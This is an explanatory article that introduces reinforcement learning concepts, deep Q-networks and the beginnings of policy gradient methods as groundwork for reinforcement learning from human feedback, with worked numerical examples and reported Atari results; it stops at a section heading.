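# Deep Q-Networks and Proximal Policy Optimisation as Foundations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

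## The terms of reinforcement learning, and text generation as a sequence of choices

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that high rewards become more frequent. Deep Q-networks (DQN) and Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) are two of its best-known algorithms, and both train neural networks. DQN estimates how much reward each available action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced DQN to learn video games from screen pixels and the score. PPO adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO to make several small, safe updates from each batch of experience,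 where earlier methods of the same family made one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the game score with a reward learned from human judgements, and is mainly used to fine-tune language models. Most early RLHF pipelines used PPO (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026, *To Critic Or Not To Critic*). DQN is less directly related to RLHF, but contributed ideas. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) initialised a Q-network from a pretrained sequence model and derived part of its reward from a frozen copy of that model, much as later RLHF systems would.

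### States, actions, rewards and returns

The *state* $s_t$ is the information available at step $t$, when an action is due. The *action* $a_t$ is what the program does next. In an Atari game the actions are the legal moves, between 4 and 18 of them in the seven games that Mnih and colleagues tried. The state takes more thought. A single frame of Pong does not show which way the ball is travelling, so they defined the state as the whole sequence of screens and actions so far, $s_t = x_1, a_1, x_2, \ldots, a_{t-1}, x_t$, where $x_t$ is the current screen. (Their network actually received the last four frames, which is enough to show motion.)

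A *policy* $\pi$ is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state:

$$\pi(a \mid s), \qquad \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 1.$$

After each action, the agent receives a *reward* $r_t = r(s_t, a_t)$, a single number. In Atari, it is the change in the score. The environment then moves to a new state with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, which depends only on the current state and action. A problem with this structure is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that once the current state is known, the earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next.

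Good play often means giving up reward now for more later, so the quantity to maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards from a step to the end of the episode (one game, say):

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The *discount* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now counts for $0.9^3 = 0.729$. At $\gamma = 1$, a delayed reward keeps its full value.

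### Writing text as a decision process

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one and adds it to the text. The model is therefore already a policy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this makes a separate policy network unnecessary, and that training only has to adjust the model's existing weights so that well-rewarded sequences become more probable.

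Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write the correspondence out in full. With $x$ for the prompt and $y_t$ for the token at step $t$ (counting from 0),

$$s_t = (x, y_0, \ldots, y_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = y_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = (x, y_0, \ldots, y_t).$$

The episode ends when the model emits a special end-of-sequence token. The reward for this last action is $R(x, y)$, the score of the finished reply, and the reward for every earlier token is 0. *Hista and Numca* (2026) uses the same scheme but also ends the episode if the reply reaches its maximum length.

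| | Atari game | Text generation |
|---|---|---|
| State | Screens and actions so far | Prompt and tokens so far |
| Actions available | 4 to 18 moves | Roughly 32,000 to 128,000 tokens |
| Next state | May involve chance | Certain: the old text plus the new token |
| Reward | Change in score after each action | Usually one score, at the end |
| Discount | Usually below 1 | Usually exactly 1 |

In text generation, the current text and the chosen token fully determine the next state, so the only randomness comes from the model's sampling. The exact probability of any reply is the product of its token probabilities. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists this deterministic transition among the special properties of text generation, along with a less convenient one, that each state is a whole piece of text, which makes the state space complex.

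The single late reward is the harder feature to handle, because a 500-token answer gets one number and there is no direct way to tell which of the 500 choices deserved it. Discounting would make this worse. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 500 tokens away would count for less than 1% of its size, so it would have little influence on how the model learns to open a long answer. Lambert argues in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the score applies to the whole reply, so there is no reason to count some tokens for less because they came early. He expects discounting may matter again for models that run code or browse the web, since each of those actions is a separate decision with its own consequences.

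### The two-token example

A small example illustrates the remaining definitions. Suppose a prompt asks for a favour and every reply is two tokens long. The first token is "Sure" or "No", with probability 0.5 each. After "Sure", the model writes "thing" with probability 0.6 and "way" with probability 0.4. After "No", it writes "way" with probability 0.9 and "thing" with probability 0.1. There is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), and the model receives the reward after the second token.

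| Reply | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sure thing | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 1 |
| Sure way | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0 |
| No way | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.4 |
| No thing | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0 |

The most probable reply is not the best one. That is the situation training is supposed to fix.

The *state value* $V$ is the expected return from a state under a given policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,].$$

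It is easiest to work backwards from the end:

$$V(\text{Sure}) = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.60$$
$$V(\text{No}) = 0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.36$$
$$V(\text{start}) = 0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.36 = 0.48$$

The table gives the same answer for the start by another route, since $0.30 \times 1 + 0.45 \times 0.4 = 0.48$.

The *action value* $Q$ is the expected return after taking a given action in a state and following the policy from then on:

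$$Q^\pi(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,G_t \text{ after taking } a \text{ in } s\,\big].$$

In text generation, the current state and the chosen token determine the next state, so this reduces to $Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) = r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})$, as Lambert notes. The first token receives no reward, so its action value is the value of the state it leads to, giving $Q(\text{start}, \text{Sure}) = 0.60$ and $Q(\text{start}, \text{No}) = 0.36$.

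The *advantage* $A$ is the difference between the two, and measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state:

$$A^\pi(s, a) = Q^\pi(s, a) - V^\pi(s).$$

The advantage of "Sure" is $0.60 - 0.48 = +0.12$, and that of "No" is $0.36 - 0.48 = -0.12$. These are equal and opposite only because the two tokens are equally likely. In general, the advantages in a state, weighted by the policy's probabilities, add up to zero. After "Sure", for instance, "thing" has probability 0.6 and advantage +0.40, while "way" has probability 0.4 and advantage −0.60, so the weighted sum is $0.6 \times 0.40 - 0.4 \times 0.60 = 0$.

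Advantages also divide the credit for a finished reply among its tokens. "No way" earned 0.4, which is 0.08 below the average of 0.48. "No" contributes −0.12 to that difference and "way" contributes +0.04, because "No" was a poor first choice but "way" was the right continuation. Many RLHF implementations skip this division and treat the whole reply as one action, so both tokens get −0.08. Lambert calls this the bandit view, after the one-armed bandit, a game with a single choice and an immediate payout. It penalises "way" for the poor choice of "No". The error averages out over many samples, because "No thing" gets a much lower −0.48, but each single reply gives a noisier signal.

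All these values belong to the current policy, faults included. $Q^*$ is the action value when every later choice is the best one:

$$Q^*(s, a) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi\,].$$

The best continuation of "Sure" is "thing", so $Q^*(\text{start}, \text{Sure}) = 1.0$. The best continuation of "No" is "way", so $Q^*(\text{start}, \text{No}) = 0.4$. The corresponding values under the current policy were 0.60 and 0.36. They are lower because the policy sometimes chooses a worse second token. The difference is much larger after "Sure", where the policy chooses the wrong token 40% of the time and each mistake lowers the reward by 1.0.

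Both measures rank "Sure" first here, but they can disagree. If the policy followed "Sure" with "thing" only 30% of the time, $Q(\text{start}, \text{Sure})$ would fall to 0.30, below the 0.36 for "No". A method guided by the current policy's values would then make "No" more likely as the first token, at least until the policy got better at choosing the second token. $Q^*$ would not change. DQN tries to learn $Q^*$, while PPO uses advantages under the current policy.

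### Samples, estimates and distances

The example has only four possible replies, but a vocabulary of 32,000 would give just over a billion two-token replies, and longer replies would be too numerous to sum over. Training therefore has to use samples. Data is *on-policy* when the actions come from the policy now in training, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$, and *off-policy* when they come from a different one, $a_t \sim \mu(\cdot \mid s_t)$ with $\mu \neq \pi$. Suppose an update raises the probability of "Sure" from 0.5 to 0.6 and leaves the second-token probabilities unchanged. The value of the start rises to $0.6 \times 0.60 + 0.4 \times 0.36 = 0.504$, but replies sampled before the update still average 0.48, so treating them as samples from the new policy would underestimate its value.

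DQN is off-policy because it learns about the highest-valued action while sometimes taking random actions to explore. PPO collects fresh data from its current policy, but the policy moves slightly away from the one that generated the data as PPO reuses each batch. For language models, the distinction between on-policy and off-policy learning is less clear in practice. Han and Hu point out that large training systems usually use different software to generate text and compute updates, and that the two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. If generation and training run at the same time, the copy of the model that generates the replies may also be some updates behind the one being trained.

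Estimates of value raise a separate choice. One can wait for the end of the episode and use the actual return $G_t$ as the training target, or one can use *bootstrapping*, which means training a value estimate towards a target that contains another value estimate:

$$\text{target} = r_t + \gamma \hat{V}(s_{t+1}),$$

where the hat marks an estimate. After the token "Sure", the actual return is 1 or 0 depending on the luck of the second draw, and only averages 0.60. A bootstrapped target puts $\hat{V}(\text{Sure})$ in its place. If that estimate is right, the noise disappears. If it stands wrongly at 0.9, every target built on it is 0.3 too high, and sampling more replies to "average it out" is no help while the estimate stays wrong. Wei and colleagues describe the bargain in these terms for PPO, whose value estimates come from a *critic*, a network trained to predict $V$: heavier bootstrapping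 typically lowers the variance and adds bias from the critic's errors.

The last term measures change in a policy. The *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) says how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi'(a \mid s)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere. Changing the first token's probabilities from 0.5/0.5 to 0.6/0.4 gives a divergence of the new policy from the old of about 0.02, and changing them to 0.9/0.1 gives about 0.37. The divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because it depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping them in the second case gives about 0.51.

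The KL divergence is used in two ways that are easy to confuse. Schulman and colleagues used it to compare the policy before and after a single update. RLHF also uses it to compare the policy with the *reference model*, the frozen copy of the language model from which fine-tuning starts, and subtracts from the reward a *KL penalty* that grows as the two diverge. Implementations of PPO commonly apply this penalty at each token, so the reward no longer arrives only at the end.

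### The three stages of RLHF

The example assumed that "Sure thing" is worth 1 and "No way" 0.4. No formula gives such values for real replies, so RLHF gets them from people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which has three stages. First, human contractors write demonstrations of good replies, and a pretrained language model learns to imitate them. Second, contractors compare the models' replies, and a separate network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which reply people would prefer. Third, reinforcement learning trains the language model to write replies that score highly with the reward model. The three stages used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts respectively, and the third needed no new human labels because the reward model scored the replies.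 The last two stages can be repeated by collecting comparisons of the improved model's replies and training a new reward model on them, although most of the comparisons used for InstructGPT came from models that had completed only the first stage.

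## Training an agent by estimating the value of each action: the deep Q-network

Given $Q^*$, an agent could choose the available action with the highest value in each state, without planning ahead or using a model of how the game works. *Q-learning*, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, estimates $Q^*$ from experience, and a deep Q-network is a neural network that produces these estimates. Combining Q-learning with a neural network is difficult because the network's training targets depend partly on its own estimates.

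### From the Bellman equation to a loss

The optimal action values obey an identity, the *Bellman equation*:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ ranges over the actions available there. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that can follow it. In the two-token example, the value of "Sure" is $0 + \max(1, 0) = 1$, as before.

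Q-learning turns this identity into an update rule. The agent starts with arbitrary estimates. Each time it takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives $r$ and arrives in $s'$, it computes a target $y$ and moves its estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way there:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(y - Q(s,a)\big)$$

Q-learning is off-policy because its target uses the next action with the highest current estimate, whatever the agent did next. If the agent wrote "Sure" and then mistakenly wrote "way", the target for "Sure" still uses the estimated value of "thing". An agent can therefore learn about the best policy even from play recorded hours ago.

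If a table holds a separate estimate for every state and action, Q-learning converges to $Q^*$, provided the agent keeps trying everything. Atari rules out a table. The network's input is four grey images of 84 × 84 pixels, 28,224 numbers in all, and most inputs never recur exactly. A network with weights $\theta$ can generalise from one screen to similar ones. Its loss is the average squared gap between target and estimate:

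$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\Big], \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

The symbol $\theta^-$ stands for an older, frozen copy of the weights. The gradient step treats $y$ as a constant, like a label in supervised learning, and changes only $\theta$.

Some earlier Q-networks took a state and an action as input and output the estimated value of that action. Every training target includes the maximum value over all actions, so with 18 joystick moves, finding that maximum took 18 passes through the network. Mnih and colleagues gave the network only the state as input and one output per action, so a single pass produces all the values. Each transition records the result of only one action, so the error is computed only for that action's output, but the update also changes the weights in the earlier layers, which all the actions share.

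### The training loop

The version from 2015, which Mnih and a larger group published in *Nature* as *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, repeats seven steps. Brunskill (2022), in *Lecture 6*, gives them as pseudocode for a Stanford course; in words, they are:

1. The agent computes $Q(s_t, a; \theta)$ for every action. With probability $\varepsilon$ it picks an action at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the highest value. This is *ε-greedy* choice.
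2. It carries out the action and observes the reward $r_t$ and the next state $s_{t+1}$.
3. It stores the transition $(s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1})$ in the *replay memory*, overwriting the oldest entry once the memory is full.
4. It draws a small random batch of transitions, a minibatch, from the memory.
5. For each transition $j$ in the minibatch, it computes the target $y_j = r_j + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{j+1}, a'; \theta^-)$ with the frozen copy, the *target network*. If the game ended at that step, the target is just $r_j$.
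6. It takes a gradient step on $(y_j - Q(s_j, a_j; \theta))^2$.
7. Every $C$ steps it copies $\theta$ into $\theta^-$.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) list the deep Q-network's settings, which they reused in their own experiments. The probability $\varepsilon$ falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first million steps, so the agent chooses every action at random at first and about one in ten later. The memory holds a million transitions, the minibatch has 32, the discount is 0.99 and $C$ is 10,000. The network updates once every four steps.

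DQN also clips rewards to between −1 and 1 so that the same learning rate works for games with very different scores. As a result, the agent receives the same reward for hitting a 10-point target as for hitting a 1,000-point one. The training loop doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, so researchers could later replace the game score with a reward learned from human comparisons.

In the two-token example, suppose the network currently estimates $Q(\text{start}, \text{Sure}) = 0.5$, and the minibatch contains the transition in which the model wrote "Sure". The reward for that token is 0. The target network gives 0.8 for "thing" and 0.1 for "way", and there is no discounting, so

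$$y = 0 + \max(0.8,\ 0.1) = 0.8, \qquad y - Q = 0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3, \qquad Q \leftarrow 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.53$$

with a step size of 0.1. (In a real network the step changes weights, so the estimate moves only approximately this far.) The policy's own probabilities appear nowhere. A target that averaged over them would have been $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.52$.

The target of 0.8 is too low, since "Sure thing" earns 1. The transition for "thing" ends the episode and has no next state, so its target is the actual reward of 1, and training on it raises the estimate for "thing" above 0.8. The target for "Sure" then rises when the network's weights are next copied to the target network. With a table of values, a reward would travel back one step per copy, which is slow in a game where the reward arrives hundreds of steps after the move that earned it.

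### What replay memory and the target network each prevent

Training directly on the stream of play would cause two problems. First, an Atari agent makes about 15 decisions a second, so 32 consecutive transitions cover about two seconds of a game and are nearly identical. A gradient step on them fits those two seconds at the expense of everything else. Second, the policy determines which data it is trained on. Mnih and colleagues give the example that if the best action is to move left, the data will come mostly from the left of the screen, and if the best action then switches to the right, the data will shift to the right as well. This feedback loop can trap the weights in a poor solution or make them diverge.

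Replay memory deals with both problems. A million transitions amount to about 18 hours of play, and a random draw from them mixes many situations and many past versions of the policy. Replay also lets DQN train on each transition eight times on average, since it draws 32 for every 4 it adds, as Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) note in *Prioritized Experience Replay*. Because old transitions come from old policies, replay requires an off-policy method, which was part of the reason for choosing Q-learning.

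The target network addresses a different instability. Consecutive screens look almost alike, so a step that raises $Q(s,a)$ tends to also raise the values in $s'$, which are used to compute the target. Suppose the update above had raised both second-token estimates by 0.03, as well as moving "Sure" from 0.5 to 0.53. Without a frozen copy of the network, the target would now be 0.83 and the error would still be 0.3. With the frozen copy, the target stays at 0.8 and the error shrinks to 0.27. Brunskill points out that the second set of weights doubles the memory needed for the network but does not double the computation.

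The drawback of freezing the target network is that its targets are out of date between copies. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the effect on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Making the interval between copies ten times longer lowered DQN's learning-curve score from 0.292 to 0.226.

The 2015 paper tested the two devices by switching each on and off. Parr (2025), in *DQN and Atari Games*, reproduces the scores for five games:

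| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Replay matters more in four of the five games, by a very wide margin in Breakout. The exception is Seaquest, where the two devices together score far more than either alone. Five games is a small sample, but the differences are too large to put down to noise. Neither device is new in principle. Parr describes how, for two decades after the 1992 backgammon program TD-Gammon, researchers tried to combine reinforcement learning with neural networks and often ended up with bad policies or weights that went to infinity. The table suggests that DQN avoided those failures largely by changing how it stored and reused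 past experience and network weights.

### Results on Atari games

The 2013 paper already had replay, but the algorithm printed in it has no separate target network. It covered seven games, with 10 million frames of training on each and the same network design and settings throughout. (One exception concerned Space Invaders. The agent acted on every fourth frame elsewhere, but at that rate the blinking lasers were invisible, so it acted on every third.)

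| Game | Best earlier learned agent | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the human expert on Breakout, Enduro and Pong. The human scores are medians after about two hours of practice. DQN fell furthest behind the expert on games that need a strategy over a long stretch of play, such as Seaquest and Q*bert. In the table, it scored higher than earlier learned agents on all seven games, but Mnih and colleagues claimed only six because an evolutionary method with a hand-built object detector did better on Space Invaders.

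The 2015 paper extended the test to 49 games, with a larger network and 50 million frames of training per game. The agent acted on every fourth frame, so these span 200 million frames of the game itself, or more than five weeks of continuous play. DQN scored higher than the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 games, and it reached more than 75% of a professional human tester's score on 29.

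The deep Q-network scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, while the human scored 4,367. The player has to climb, jump and dodge through a long sequence of moves before the first reward, and ε-greedy exploration amounts to pressing random buttons. Schaul and colleagues use a toy problem to show how badly this scales. If an agent must choose correctly between two actions $n$ times in a row, and one mistake ends the episode, random play succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$, or about once in a million attempts when $n = 20$. Replay and a target network don't help until the agent finds a reward, because there is no reward to learn from.

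### Overestimation from the maximum

The maximum in the target causes a more subtle failure, because it tends to select estimates that are too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0.5, and each estimate is independently 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is 0.6 three times in four, so it averages 0.55.

The bias usually grows with the number of actions. If all true values are 0 and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate is on average about 1.8 standard deviations too high for 18 actions and about 4 for 20,000, which is closer to the size of a language model's vocabulary. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that if every action has the same true value, and the estimates average to that value but are not all correct, the highest estimate must be too high. This holds whether the errors come from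 chance, too little data or a network that is too rigid.

Overestimating every action's value by the same amount would do no harm, because the ranking of actions would not change. In practice the errors differ between states, and bootstrapping carries them back into the values of earlier states. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN's estimates with the returns its policies earned and found overestimation in all 49 games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates rose far above any plausible value, and scores fell as the estimates rose. In Pong, DQN overestimated only slightly and played optimally.

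*Double Q-learning*, which van Hasselt had proposed in 2010, uses one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it. In the example with two equal actions, suppose a second, independent set of estimates supplies the value. The choice still favours lucky errors in the first set, but those errors say nothing about the second, and the average returns to 0.5. DQN already has two networks, so the change costs almost nothing. The current network selects, and the target network evaluates:

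$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s',\ \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\ \theta^-\big)$$

The result, Double DQN, raised the median score over 49 games from 93.5% to 114.7%, where 0% is random play and 100% is the human level, with all DQN's other settings unchanged. The score on Road Runner rose from 233% to 617%, but the score on Centipede fell from 63% to 21%.

The two networks are also far from independent, since one is an old copy of the other, so *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the repair as partial. Immediately after each copy, the two are identical and Double DQN is the same as ordinary Q-learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues tripled the interval between copies in a tuned version to reduce this effect. But a longer interval also makes the targets staler, which has been found to slow learning, so the best interval is a compromise that has to be determined by experiment.

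### Divergence

Estimates can also grow without limit when there is no maximum and no noise. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain this with an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. State A leads to state B, and every reward is 0, so both values should be 0. A single weight $w$ determines both estimates, with $V(A) = w$ and $V(B) = 2w$. An update to A uses the target $\gamma \times 2w$, so the weight changes by

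$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(2\gamma w - w) = \alpha\,(2\gamma - 1)\,w$$

If $\gamma$ exceeds one half, the change has the same sign as $w$, so each update moves $w$ further from 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, each update makes $w$ 9.8% larger, and after 100 updates to A alone, $w$ is more than 11,000 times its starting value.

This can happen only when three conditions hold together, which Sutton and Barto's textbook calls the *deadly triad*. The first is function approximation, because A and B share a weight and correcting A's estimate also changes B's. The second is bootstrapping, because the target for A contains the estimate for B. The third is off-policy data. An agent that learned from its own visits in their natural proportions would also update B repeatedly, and those updates would pull $w$ back towards 0. A table of separate values, or targets made of actual returns, would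 also prevent the runaway.

Training can diverge even without a deep network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with Baird's 1995 counterexample, a small process in which linear value estimates diverge. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the problem to bootstrapping methods generally not minimising a fixed objective. In ordinary gradient descent the objective stays the same, but with bootstrapping each update can change it. On-policy data help but do not rule out divergence with a neural network, and *Learning to Play* (2026) refers to cases where on-policy training also diverges.

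DQN meets all three conditions, and the target network does not remove any of them. In the example with one weight, a frozen copy $w^-$ fixes the target for A at $1.98\,w^-$. The weight $w$ settles at that value, and the next update copies it into $w^-$, which raises the target again. So $w$ nearly doubles with every update and still grows without bound, though more slowly than without a target network.

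To understand why DQN works, Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues looked for divergence in 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings and three runs of each. All the runs used replay memory. With clipped rewards and a discount of 0.99, no true value can exceed $1/(1 - 0.99) = 100$, so any larger estimate must be wrong. They called estimates above this limit *soft divergence*.

With Q-learning and no target network, value estimates exceeded 100 in 61% of runs. Correcting the overestimation while still taking values from the live network reduced this to 33%. With Double DQN, which uses both the correction and a target network, it was about 10%. Estimates often rose above a million and then came back down, but they did not grow without limit in any run. The same recovery occurs in the example with states A and B if the value function has one more adjustable parameter.

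In 2015 van Hasselt and colleagues suggested that overestimation, rather than the deadly triad, caused the instability they saw in Asterix and Wizard of Wor. The later experiment suggests that both contribute. Soft divergence became more common when the distribution of replayed data differed more from the policy's own, and much less common with less bootstrapping. For Q-learning without a target network, waiting ten steps instead of one before using an estimate cut the rate from 94% to 21%. Larger networks made soft divergence slightly more common, although they might have been expected to behave more like tables. Each run lasted only about 20 million frames, a tenth of the usual length, so the experiment could have missed failures that develop late.

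In runs with impossible value estimates, the agent usually played badly, but in some with estimates around 1,000 it played reasonably well, presumably because the actions were still ranked correctly. The best configuration overall used ten-step returns and uniform replay without a target network, which suggests that the target network is one of several remedies.

### Prioritised replay, Rainbow and later agents

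Uniform replay spends as much effort on a transition that the network already predicts perfectly as on one that it gets badly wrong. Schaul and colleagues replaced it with *prioritised replay*, in which the chance of drawing transition $i$ depends on its last recorded error $\delta_i = y_i - Q(s_i, a_i)$:

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\,\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,\alpha}}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon$$

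Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the preference (it is not the step size), and the small constant $\epsilon$ ensures that every transition can be drawn. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the value chosen for this version, a transition with an error of 0.3 is drawn about four times as often as one with an error of 0.03. Replaying surprising events more often would distort the averages that the network is supposed to learn, so each drawn transition also gets a weight that shrinks its update as its sampling probability rises. DQN with prioritised replay beat DQN with uniform replay on 41 of 49 games. However, strong prioritisation raised Double DQN's rate of soft divergence from 2% to 23% in the soft-divergence experiment.

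Rainbow, from 2018, combined six improvements to DQN. Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond The Rainbow*, rank them by their effect on performance:

1. Prioritised replay.
2. Multi-step targets, which add up three actual rewards before bootstrapping.
3. Distributional learning, which predicts the whole range of possible returns instead of their mean.
4. Noisy networks, which explore by adding learned random noise to the weights.
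5. A duelling architecture, which estimates the state value and the advantages in separate streams and adds them.
6. Double Q-learning.

Double Q-learning contributed the least, although it had brought large gains to plain DQN. The other parts may already reduce some of the overestimation it corrects. For example, multi-step targets depend less on the maximum estimated action value.

Clark and colleagues then added six more improvements and trained the resulting agent on a desktop PC. The middle half of its Atari scores averages 7.4 times the human level, compared with 1.9 times for Rainbow, and it equals or beats human experts on 52 of 60 games. Training takes under 12 hours per game, compared with 35 for Rainbow. The same agent learned to finish the last level of Super Mario Galaxy and to win consistently on Mario Kart Wii's Rainbow Road, tasks on which Rainbow stalled. A larger image-processing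 network made the most difference. The new agent drops double Q-learning because its target averages over the next actions instead of taking the maximum.

Other work has simplified the method. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) removes both the replay memory and the target network. It proves that LayerNorm, a form of normalisation inside the network, can make temporal difference learning converge even with off-policy data, and it runs many copies of the game in parallel to supply the variety that replay provided. Its algorithm, PQN, is competitive with Rainbow on Atari and up to 50 times faster than DQN. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) tests a new remedy for the underlying instability on 26 Atari games, with only 100,000 steps of play in each, so agents have to reuse their data heavily.

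PPO was the most popular reinforcement learning method in autumn 2025, according to Parr, but value-based agents remain very strong in games with a short list of possible moves. They have also made progress on the games on which the original DQN failed. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) built an agent called Wayfarer from Rainbow's components. Its main network estimates the values of both joystick moves and *options*, which are skills that last for many steps, such as crossing a room. The agent discovers these skills without using the score. It learns features of the game that change slowly as it moves about, then trains two skills for each feature, one to increase it and one to decrease it. The agent uses these skills to explore, in place of some of the random button-pressing. On ten of the hardest Atari games, Wayfarer has the best results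 of any agent that learns from a single stream of play, and some of its largest gains are on Montezuma's Revenge.

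## Training an agent by adjusting action probabilities: policy gradients and critics

A DQN agent picks the action with the highest estimate, so when two estimates are nearly equal, a tiny change in either can switch the agent from one action to the other. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester and colleagues) describes these jumps as a key obstacle to proving that value-based methods converge. A *policy gradient* method instead trains a network that outputs the action probabilities, as a language model already does. A small change in the weights then makes only a small change in behaviour.

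### From the expected return to an update rule

Let $\tau$ stand for a whole episode, $R(\tau)$ for its return, and $p_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ produces it. The quantity to maximise is the expected return:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)$$

In the two-token example, this sum has four terms and comes to 0.48. Training needs the gradient $\nabla J$, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises $J$ fastest. Differentiating term by term gives $\sum_\tau \nabla p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)$. This sum is hard to compute because it runs over every possible episode and is no longer an average that samples could estimate.

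The *log-derivative identity* turns it back into an average. The derivative of $\ln p$ is $\nabla p / p$, so $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \ln p$, and

$$\nabla J = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)\, \nabla \ln p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\, \nabla \ln p_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses, as Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, write it. The logarithm makes this product a sum:

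$$\ln p_\theta(\tau) = \ln p(s_0) + \sum_t \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \sum_t \ln p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Only the middle sum contains $\theta$, so the other terms vanish on differentiation:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(\tau)\, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The environment need not be differentiable, or even known, because the gradient passes through the policy alone and the return is a number that multiplies it. That number can come from an Atari emulator, a physics simulator or a person's rating. Changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits, but Sutton and colleagues proved that the gradient needs no term for this change.

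An action cannot affect rewards that arrived before it, so the return from that step onwards, $G_t$, can replace $R(\tau)$. The earlier rewards contribute nothing on average and only add noise. The resulting update, with step size $\alpha$, is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t G_t\, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Each action becomes more probable in proportion to the return that followed it. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this family of rules REINFORCE, for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the step size, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a reference level, and the characteristic eligibility is the gradient of the log-probability. Williams also covered the case where a single reward arrives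 at the end of an episode, as is usual in RLHF.

### Noise, and why a baseline does no harm

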